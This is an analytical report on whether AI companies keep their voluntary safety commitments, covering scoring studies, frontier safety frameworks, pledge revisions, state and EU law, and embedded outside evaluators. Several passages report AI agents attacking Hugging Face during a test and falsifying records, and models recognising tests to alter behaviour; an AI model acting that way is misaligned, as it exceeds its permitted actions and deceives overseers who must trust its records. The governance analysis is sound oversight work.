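*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company rewards outsiders who report flaws in its AI systems. A company earned a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 out of 30, and Apple scored lowest, with four.

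The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy of a model. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have kept its commitment. A company that describes its security in detail may help thieves, and only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required the companies to publish anything.

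High scores can mislead too. The companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated images and sound so that people can recognise them, but half of them made no models that generate either. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, but doing so also advertises the models. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company's other conduct conflicted with it. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation there.

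The vague wording of the commitments made them hard to score. For example, the White House never defined what it means to "empower" a trust and safety team, and only Google and Inflection earned the point for that indicator. Two researchers separately judged all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6% of them. They would have agreed on about half if each had awarded points at random to 53% of the combinations. The whole team settled the disputed scores by discussion.

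The study also can't show whether signing the commitments changed what the companies did. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The members may be more careful, or they may just be large companies that publish more.

### What the safety frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined a newer promise, made by AI companies at a 2024 summit in Seoul, to publish frontier safety frameworks. By the time of the study, twelve companies had published one, but six other signatories, including Mistral and Inflection, had not. Those six clearly broke their promise, and anyone can verify this by checking whether the document exists.

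The researchers, from the risk management organisation SaferAI, scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm, detailed commitment earned more than a sentence about what the company "may" do. The median score was 18%.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Commitment to halt development if safeguards fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
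| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 50% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 25% or less |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 50% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 20% | 25% or less |

Anthropic's scores are for its May 2025 policy, which it has since replaced. The scores measure what the written policy covered, not whether the company followed it. The policy covered about a third of what Stelling and colleagues would expect from an industry with decades of practice in managing danger.

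Governance had the widest gap between what companies typically wrote and the best that any of them wrote. A framework that copied the best provision on each point from any of the 12 would score 75% for governance. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, did not mention internal audit. None promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. Companies in other industries have long had risk officers and auditors, so AI companies could improve here without inventing anything. Low scores for measuring the risk that a model will escape human control are easier to excuse, because that risk is much harder to measure.

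G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, came second for governance with 38%. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, a conflict of interest that the researchers disclose. They suggest that companies outside the leading group may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

All these scores rate companies' written policies. OpenAI received 90% for board oversight because of the powers its framework gives the SSC, although outsiders still don't know whether the committee heard about the warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. Stelling and colleagues say they may underrate a company with good habits and sparse documents, or overrate one that writes good policies but doesn't follow them.

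### A good grade four days before the attack

Other ratings cover more than the frameworks. The *AI Safety Index* (summer 2026) is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies in six areas for it. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives Anthropic's overall score as 2.66, or C+, on a scale where an A is worth 4. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. In governance and accountability, the best grade was a B and four companies failed.

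The reviewers relied on public data and on what the companies told them, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey. Mistral, which came last, said the index did not suit its approach of releasing models that anyone can download and modify. A low grade may therefore reflect poor safety work, an unanswered survey, or an index that does not suit the company's approach.

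Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026, online summary), which came out on 7 July, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because the company used a broad set of tests and worked with a range of outside testers. Four days later, OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own tests. The reviewers could not have known about the internal warning of 27 June. Their praise may have been accurate, since a company can test for many dangers and still run a test unsafely. But anyone who took the grade as a measure of how safely OpenAI handled its models would have been badly misled.

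Ratings also disagree. Stelling and colleagues rated Meta one point higher than Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch, a website that considers a wider range of practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Meta's framework contained more explicit commitments, but the wider ratings also cover things like published safety research. Which company an investor or regulator considers safer will depend on whether they give more weight to explicit commitments or to these wider practices.

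### What ethics staff saw from the inside

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that more organisations were adopting policies on responsible AI, but the number of policies doesn't show whether organisations follow them. The best systematic evidence on that comes from two sets of interviews with AI ethics staff, which mostly concern problems such as unfair treatment of different groups of users. Researchers completed both sets before Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023.

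*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Their coworkers were usually friendly and agreed with their aims, but difficulties began when a recommendation threatened a launch date. Ethics staff often heard about a product only after engineers had trained the model, when changes were expensive, and they had no authority to require those changes.

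The companies also rewarded people for hitting numerical targets such as revenue or monthly users. An intern at one large company had to prove that a safer product would lose less money than a harmful one, and never saw evidence strong enough to persuade anyone. The same intern had three bosses in three months. Such frequent reorganisations set back staff who depended on personal contacts, because they had to start again each time a team moved.

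Some approaches did work. Product teams accepted advice more readily at the design stage, before they had a deadline to meet. One woman avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. Another interviewee was told early on that adding a single ethics measure to the chief executive's main targets would have changed everything.

In interviews between February and July 2023, Ahlawat and colleagues found that some companies had gone further. These companies required an ethics review before release, as they did for privacy and security, and named people had to approve each stage. The ethics reviews had often been optional until senior leaders supported making them compulsory. Reviewers could then require essential changes before a launch and schedule the rest for later versions.

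Even compulsory reviews did not always give reviewers much influence. A scientist at a company with well-established release procedures was brought in three months before a major launch and told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." Ethics staff had more control over measuring problems than over fixing them, because measurement didn't interfere with anyone's work. They did best when they could present a problem as a matter of product quality or future regulation. Other problems rarely received attention.

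This last finding is worrying for catastrophic risks. Sales teams will want to fix a chatbot that insults its users, because it is a bad product. But a model that could help one user in ten million build a weapon may be an excellent product for everybody else, so safety staff can't rely on commercial arguments to delay its release and need their own authority to do so.

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people for their interviews, but many refused because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Those who did talk may have been unusually frustrated, and they saw only their side of each dispute. Stelling and colleagues suggest interviews as one way to compare the newer safety frameworks with practice. Until somebody conducts such interviews on a similar scale, the older studies are useful mainly for showing that researchers should check when reviewers first hear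 about a model and what happens if they object.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

The alleged breach that OpenAI's critics cite most often concerns computing power. In July 2023, OpenAI created a "superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over the next four years. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported the same month that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that the team had never received close to 20%.

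If this is right, it looks like policy–practice decoupling, and Leike's public complaint makes the anonymous accounts more believable. It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the pledge is ambiguous. It could mean that OpenAI would devote a fifth of the chips it had secured by July 2023 to alignment throughout the four years, or that it would use an equivalent amount of computing at any time before July 2027. Under the second reading, OpenAI could give the team very little in the first year and catch up later. The pledge also covered only what OpenAI had already secured, so its share of the company's total computing power would shrink as OpenAI bought more.

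In the summer of 2024, Sam Altman restated the commitment as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the whole company. This might be a larger amount, but it is for a different purpose, because safety efforts could include the filters and monitoring that OpenAI needs to sell its products, which the original team was not set up to work on. Within about a year, OpenAI had thus rewritten a commitment it may have broken, and it has never published the figures that would show whether it kept either version.

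### Grok 4 and the missing thresholds

xAI's conduct in 2025 is easier to follow because the documents have dates. In a draft framework that February, the company said it would share the results of its safety evaluations. In July it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results. xAI could argue that a draft did not bind it.

The draft had also set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4's results on cybersecurity tests exceeded these thresholds. The final framework, published in August, left them out and weakened several promises. For example, xAI replaced a promise to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases with a statement that it "may" do so.

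Of the revisions discussed here, xAI's fits the pattern of evasion best. The company loosened the rule after releasing a model that exceeded its limit, and gave no clear reason. It is unknown whether the people who rewrote the framework had seen the test results.

### A test that Claude outgrew

Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 shows that a company can follow its own rule and learn little from it. The policy then in force required Anthropic to determine whether a new model could fully automate the work of one of its entry-level researchers. Anthropic ran its tests and published the results in the system card, a long report on the model's capabilities and risks. In the card, it acknowledged that the model had done so well on most of the automated tests that they could no longer help rule out this capability.

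Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its staff instead. None of the 16 participants believed the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

Staff who use a model every day probably know a good deal about what it can't do, and Anthropic deserves credit for admitting the problem. But 16 opinions are weak evidence for a decision of this kind. If one in six employees had thought the model could replace a junior researcher, a random sample of 16 would still have missed all of them about 5% of the time. The respondents also worked for the company that wanted to release the model.

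An external review might not have caught this weakness. Anthropic's policy provided for one about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could have confirmed that Anthropic had assessed the model as required without having to judge whether a staff survey was an adequate method.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

On 24 February, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a third version. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause training more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The new version no longer committed it to do so regardless of its competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic instead promised regular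 reports on the risks of its models and a public roadmap of safety goals.

Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, as had just happened with Opus 4.6. It doubted that any company could achieve the strictest safeguards without help from governments, which had been slow to act. It also argued that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do leading safety research. Co-founder Jared Kaplan told TIME that stopping alone would not have helped anyone.

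The old pledge was also less strict than it sounded. Stelling and colleagues point to a clause in the 2025 version that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor had developed the same dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to act. The third version applied the same principle to pausing.

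Critics answer that a promise to pause is only worth having when it is hard to keep. Anthropic made its promise in 2023 knowing that it had competitors. If every company's caution depends on what the others do, each can use the others to justify lowering its standards, and standards may fall everywhere without anyone choosing it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the reviewers for the safety index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned commitments to pause. Chris Painter of METR told TIME he worried that without fixed thresholds, danger might build up gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

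Supporters of flexible policies reply that rigid commitments can distort risk assessment. If finding a danger would automatically halt the company's main project, its evaluators have a strong reason not to find one. This concern is serious, but it is also a reason to use evaluators who don't work for the company.

Anthropic loosened the rule in the same month that its tests stopped giving a clear answer, and people who approved the change owned shares in the company. But unlike xAI, it announced the change openly and explained it at length. Anthropic had learned about the limits of its tests, but uncertainty about a model's abilities could equally have been a reason for more caution. The argument about competitors seems to have mattered more, and on that point the revision was a retreat, even if the old promise had been unwise. Anthropic still exercised some restraint, as its pauses that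 summer showed.

### The records that would settle these cases

| Case | How it looks from outside | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computing pledge, July 2023 | Possible breach, then a rewritten rule | The amount secured by July 2023; how much went to alignment research each month; the requests that leaders refused |
| xAI's framework, February to August 2025 | Breach of a draft promise, then a rewritten rule | The date on which xAI had Grok 4's test results, and messages about why it removed the thresholds |
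| Anthropic's test of Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Rule followed, with doubtful effect | The survey's questions and individual answers; independent trials of whether the model could do a junior researcher's job |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause, February 2026 | Rewritten rule | Dated drafts; board minutes and the trustees' advice; whether the old policy would have stopped a model then in development |

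Most of these records probably exist, and few would help a competitor or a criminal. A company could give the sensitive ones to an outside reviewer without publishing them. It could also explain its revisions as it makes them, which would take almost no effort. When Google DeepMind issued the third version of its framework, it removed the names of the three councils that reviewed its decisions and referred instead to an "appropriate governance function". The earlier version's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example, but the new one referred only to "historical rates". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. The company may have had good reasons, and its internal practice may not have changed.

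Outsiders can catch a company breaking a rule that names a committee and a number, but they can hardly prove that it broke a rule about appropriate functions and historical rates. A company that makes its promises vaguer in this way may therefore appear to later researchers to break fewer of them.

The known cases are also a poor sample of what companies do. A breach can lead to a resignation, a lawsuit or a leak, while a routine decision to follow the rules rarely makes the news. Suppose a company makes 100 safety decisions and follows its policy in 90 of them. If outsiders learn of five of the ten breaches but only three of the 90 decisions that followed the policy, they might conclude that the company usually breaks its rules.

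The public record can also be biased in the companies' favor. Companies announce the delays that make them look responsible, and confidentiality agreements keep some breaches hidden. Nobody noticed for about a year that xAI had given up its public benefit status. To learn how often a company follows its policy, outsiders would need a list of every occasion when the policy required a decision, including those that caused no scandal, with the date of each decision and the name of the person who made it.

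## Can law and outside auditors make internal rules binding?

Outsiders can hold a company to its safety policy only if they can demand the relevant records or punish a breach. Shareholders, state attorneys general, the European Commission and employees each have some power to do this. Since September 2026, AI companies have also promised to give outside auditors access.

### Suing over the balance

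OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law, and only their shareholders can sue over how the directors balance the interests they must weigh. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed, at least 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

Listing greatly reduces the stake shareholders need to sue a company this large. Two per cent of Anthropic would be worth $30 billion at $1.5 trillion, its expected valuation in October. Because Anthropic is now listed, $2 million worth is enough, or about one part in 750,000 of the company. Two hundred people with $10,000 of shares each could sue together. OpenAI Group is unlisted, so if it were worth $1 trillion, plaintiffs would need $20 billion of its shares. That rules out almost everyone except large investors such as Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation.

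Most plaintiffs would probably still lose. A Delaware court accepts a balancing decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest, and chose something that a person of ordinary, sound judgement could approve. Releasing a model after a month of tests would easily meet that standard. Shareholders who sue on the company's behalf must also normally have owned shares when the directors acted, so a campaign group could not buy shares after an accident in order to sue. A successful suit would more likely bring a court order than damages, because Delaware largely protects directors of public benefit corporations from paying for honest mistakes.

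OpenAI's rule that directors consider only its mission in safety decisions might support a stronger case, because a plaintiff could argue simply that the directors considered profit, without having to show that they weighed it unreasonably.

### The duty to monitor

Delaware directors also have a *Caremark* duty, named after a 1996 case, to oversee the company. They breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious problems to the board, or if they have one but knowingly ignore its warnings. The 2% and $2 million thresholds do not apply to claims that directors breached this duty.

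In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court applied the duty to Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the shareholder's complaint, the board had no food safety committee, no regular discussion of food safety, and no rule requiring managers to report problems to it. Managers had received years of worrying inspection results. The court let the case go ahead because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. Following food regulations did not excuse the directors from monitoring the risk themselves. The case later settled for $60 million.

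Dangerous behaviour by models is at least as central a risk for an AI company as listeria is for an ice cream maker. But OpenAI and Anthropic both have board committees for safety, so a plaintiff could hardly claim that either company had no reporting system. The plaintiff would have to prove that directors knew of a warning and ignored it. If OpenAI's directors never heard about the alert of 27 June, for example, they cannot have ignored it. *Caremark* therefore gives directors a strong reason to create a reporting system but a weaker one to make sure that warnings reach them.

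The courts have also been more willing to find a breach when a company broke the law than when it took a business risk that went wrong. This distinction matters more now that several governments have started turning safety policies into legal duties. Even a successful claim would do little for the victims of an accident, because any damages go to the company.

### What the attorneys general can reach

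A state attorney general can ask a court to stop a charity from misusing its assets, to recover them, or to remove directors who have breached their duties. In 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California could use this power to obstruct OpenAI's restructuring, and they used that leverage to win concessions, which Cozen O'Connor's *CA And DE AGs Secure Safety And Oversight Commitments* (2025) summarises. They don't have this power over Anthropic, Meta or SpaceX, because those companies were not built on a charity's assets.

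California's lawsuit of November 2026 rests instead on unfair competition and public nuisance law, which could apply to any AI company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Rob Bonta, the attorney general, called the attack on Hugging Face one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The state's unfair competition law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each incident as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000, but it could also find many violations in a single incident. The injunction California wants could cost OpenAI much more if it restricts how the company tests its models.

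### When a safety policy becomes law

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a frontier safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. A company that fails to follow its framework breaks the law and can be fined, whereas previously it risked only its reputation.

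| Law | Who enforces it | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | California's attorney general | Publish and follow a framework; report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days; make no false statements about compliance | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | New York's attorney general | Publish a framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
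| The EU's AI Act, with fines for these models since August 2026 | The European Commission | Assess and reduce "systemic" risks; report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American state fines are tiny for companies of this size. Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, or $1 million about every two and a half minutes. The state fines therefore mainly serve to establish in public that a company broke its word. The European Commission can impose a fine that would matter to shareholders, since three per cent of Meta's revenue would be about $6 billion.

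Companies can show they comply with the EU's rules by following its code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but the AI Act binds it anyway. Under the code, a company generally has to let independent evaluators test a new model, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or no qualified evaluator is available. SB 53 has no comparable requirement.

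Illinois's SB 315 goes further than the other two state laws by requiring annual audits from 2028. An auditor could find breaches that an attorney general would never hear about. Whether the audits improve safety will depend on whether auditors can question the company's tests as well as its paperwork. Anthropic's former policy, for example, limited outside reviewers to checking procedure.

The attack on Hugging Face shows how much room these laws leave for interpretation. Most of SB 53's definitions of a critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic damage, and the attack caused none of these. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents tampered with records during a hacking test, so a lawyer could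 argue either way about whether this provision applies.

### Protection for employees who report

Employees are often the only people who know that a company has broken its own policy. SB 53 forbids AI developers from retaliating against staff responsible for assessing or managing the gravest risks for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law. The largest developers must also have an anonymous reporting channel and tell their directors about the reports every quarter. Anthropic's listing adds federal protection for employees who report securities fraud, which could include lying to investors about safety.

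But California's SB 53 covers disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the authority to act, not to journalists or outside researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed. They had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI said it dismissed them for improperly sharing information during an outside collaboration. OpenAI may have had good grounds, but other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators, and the law would give them little protection if they misjudged what they could share.

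### How companies come to define compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued from the 1990s that organisations help decide what the law requires of them. Her main example was the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work but did not say how an employer could prove that it treated people fairly. Employers responded by creating equal opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these structures to one another as the way to comply, although a company could have all of them and still discriminate.

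Judges then began to treat the structures as evidence of fair treatment. In a 2011 study, Edelman and colleagues examined about 1,000 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to them, often without asking whether the structures worked. Companies had supplied the standard by which courts judged them, which Edelman called "legal endogeneity", meaning that the law's content comes partly from the organisations it regulates.

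Meyer and Rowan explained why a company might adopt a policy for show. Edelman added that courts may later accept such a policy as compliance. SB 53 makes this easier, because the legislature openly left the company to write the standard. But the law also requires the company to do what it has written, a protection that the early civil rights laws lacked. This makes it riskier for a company to ignore its framework, but also gives it a reason to promise less.

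### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI published a second safety document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026. It is OpenAI's designated framework under SB 53 and its public summary for the EU code. The Preparedness Framework of April 2025 remains in force. Not For Private Gain calls the new document "a watered-down version" of the earlier one and points out that OpenAI risks penalties under SB 53 only if it breaks the new document.

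| Subject | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A model at the most dangerous level | OpenAI halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards | OpenAI does not deploy the model until the remaining risk is acceptable; no explicit halt to development |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered if they are agents that substantially advance the frontier, or could be dangerous during development | Covered "in some cases", where a model might get around oversight |
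| Outside testing | OpenAI "will" arrange it if it considers this warranted and feasible | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Manipulation of the public | Left to other policies | Included, but the approach is "exploratory" |
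| A rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own safeguards under certain conditions | No such exception |

The critics' best point is that only the older document requires OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches the highest level of cyber capability, though both documents define that level in almost identical words. If OpenAI had kept training such a model without specifying safeguards, it would have broken its older policy but apparently not the new framework, which California can enforce. The research prototype that caused most of the damage at Hugging Face was not meant for release, so the new framework might have covered it only as one of the "cases" that OpenAI leaves undefined.

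The difference on outside testing is smaller than the critics suggest, because the older promise already depended on OpenAI's judgement. The new framework is also stricter in several ways. It requires OpenAI to consider much smaller disasters, treat loss of human control as a separate category, and publish its reasons for material changes. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued after the 2025 revision that the older document was not much of a commitment, partly because OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

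By contrast, OpenAI (2026) said when it published the new framework that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. By its account, the new framework explains how the company meets its legal duties, while the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond them. The laws also use their own definitions and computing thresholds, which is a legitimate reason to write a separate document.

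Edelman's theory fits part of this well. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the new framework, while the Safety Advisory Group oversees the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says it designed the new framework to meet "baseline legal requirements". Not For Private Gain adds that some critics had already accused OpenAI of breaking California's law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex in February, three months before the new framework appeared. The accusation gave OpenAI a reason to reduce its legal exposure, but it does not show that this was the motive. The lower threshold for harm came from the legislature, so influence has run in both directions. The last step in Edelman's account, in which courts accept the company's version of compliance, has not happened, because no court is known to have ruled on either framework.

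OpenAI would weaken the critics' case if it kept the halt and finished the rewrite of its Preparedness Framework that it announced in August. As of early December, the latest publicly known version was from April 2025, nearly 20 months earlier. The safety reviews OpenAI described in November may be better than the old text, but until OpenAI writes them into a framework, outsiders have no settled version to compare its conduct with.

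### An accord with deadlines but no penalty

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker NVIDIA. The signatories agreed to four layers of checks: internal controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team to test those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the other three. This resembles the three lines of defence that banks use, with an outsider and the board added.

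Nobody can sue to enforce the accord. It creates no regulatory requirements, and Trump described it as morally binding. The signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a single way of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can choose an evaluator and agree the scope of the work with it. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that the president had ordered a voluntary system of pre-release government scrutiny as recently as June, and that the accord moved towards what he called "self-policing".

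Officials and companies added dates on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. They committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committee review compliance by the same day. The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are agreed minimum standards to check against.

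The accord could still change how independent directors at Meta and SpaceX learn of bad news. If both companies have an auditor report directly to these directors, they will no longer depend entirely on managers for it, though the founders could still replace directors who act on what they learn. The deadlines make it easy to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but what the auditor may examine and publish is more important.

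### Evaluators inside OpenAI

Anthropic pledged in September to admit independent evaluators and give them the same access as employees, and Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. By 16 November, when it published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI had signed agreements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Transluce, which studies AI behaviour and the tests used to measure it; and Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models.

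| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they may talk to |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run at first; a broader study of monitoring is not yet agreed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; it cannot publish results on models used only internally |
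| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

The access is real, and according to ITPro it may include OpenAI's unreleased model versions, source code, training data and monitoring systems. METR can set its own priorities within the run it examines, and it will look for failures that OpenAI's monitors may have missed. After the attack on Hugging Face, the investigators from METR and Redwood had six days at OpenAI, while Apollo's team has four months.

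However, the evaluators can see much less than an employee can. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the programme much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. A worried employee would probably not accept that condition. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

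Mother Jones's *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the members of the evaluators' teams and sets different terms for each organisation. Mother Jones's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms support much of the complaint. Goodfire's independence is the most doubtful. It was hired partly to help OpenAI debug its models, and The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned down a sale, which suggests that it values its independence. Even so, its work looks more like consulting than auditing.

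Apollo has the clearest right to publish. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Readers would then at least know that something was missing, which most company safety reports do not reveal.

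More access would not solve every problem. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that disclosure works well when a company is hiding something an expert could understand, but less well when a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour. METR faced a similar problem at OpenAI with the records that agents had falsified. Rost's comparison of six governance arrangements rests on one person's ratings, and he acknowledges that it cannot separate the effect of capable models from that of weak institutions.

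Rost also uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, which requires that someone be able to see what an organisation does, make it justify itself, and impose consequences. The embedded evaluators can see some of what OpenAI does and have a little power to make it justify itself. They cannot stop a training run or fine the company. But an attorney general who reads their reports might find evidence of a breach, and the Safety and Security Committee could halt a release because of the evaluators' findings.

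No evaluator appears to have published a report from the programme by early December. If work began when OpenAI announced the agreements, Transluce's six weeks end in late December and Apollo's four months in mid-March 2027. As thezvi points out, none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce may come closest to this in a second assessment planned for early 2027, when OpenAI intends to give it information on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

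## What makes these arrangements last or erode?

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have each changed who holds power over the company at least twice. Some changes tightened the limits on the people in charge, and others loosened them.

| Company and date | Change | Constraint added or removed | Who gained power |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2015 | Founded as a nonprofit | Added | The nonprofit's directors |
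| OpenAI, 2019 | Adds a capped-profit business | Both: it capped investors' profits, but the company now had investors to satisfy | Investors |
| OpenAI, November 2023 | Three directors leave after dismissing Altman | Removed in practice, though the rules stayed the same | Altman |
| OpenAI, September 2024 | The board defines the Safety and Security Committee's authority | Added | The committee |
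| OpenAI, October 2025 | The business becomes a PBC | Both: the profit caps ended, but directors may consider only the mission on safety | Investors and two attorneys general |
| Anthropic, 2021 | Founded as a PBC, with plans for a trust | Added on paper | Nobody yet |
| Anthropic, 2023 | The trust receives its special stock | Added | The trustees, in stages |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | The trust gains the right to elect four of seven directors | Added | The trustees |
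| Anthropic, November 2026 | Founder LLC receives 50.1% of general votes | Removed: investors can no longer outvote the founders | The co-founders |
| xAI, 2023 | Founded as a Nevada PBC | Added on paper | Nobody |
| xAI, May 2024 | Drops its PBC status | Removed | Musk |
| xAI, February 2026 | SpaceX acquires it | Little change, since Musk controlled both | Musk |
| xAI, June 2026 | SpaceX lists its shares | Both: more disclosure, but tight limits on shareholder lawsuits | Musk, who kept control |

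Most of the added constraints came from a company's founding plans or from pressure by an attorney general. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is the main exception. Companies have found it harder to add limits later, when investors, suppliers and staff already have something to lose.

### Suppliers who are also shareholders

Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on data centres through 2045, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, which relays a report in Fortune. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article co-written by a bot, puts the contractual commitments due in the year after 30 September at $70.7 billion. That averages $17.7 billion a quarter, more than Anthropic's entire third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion.

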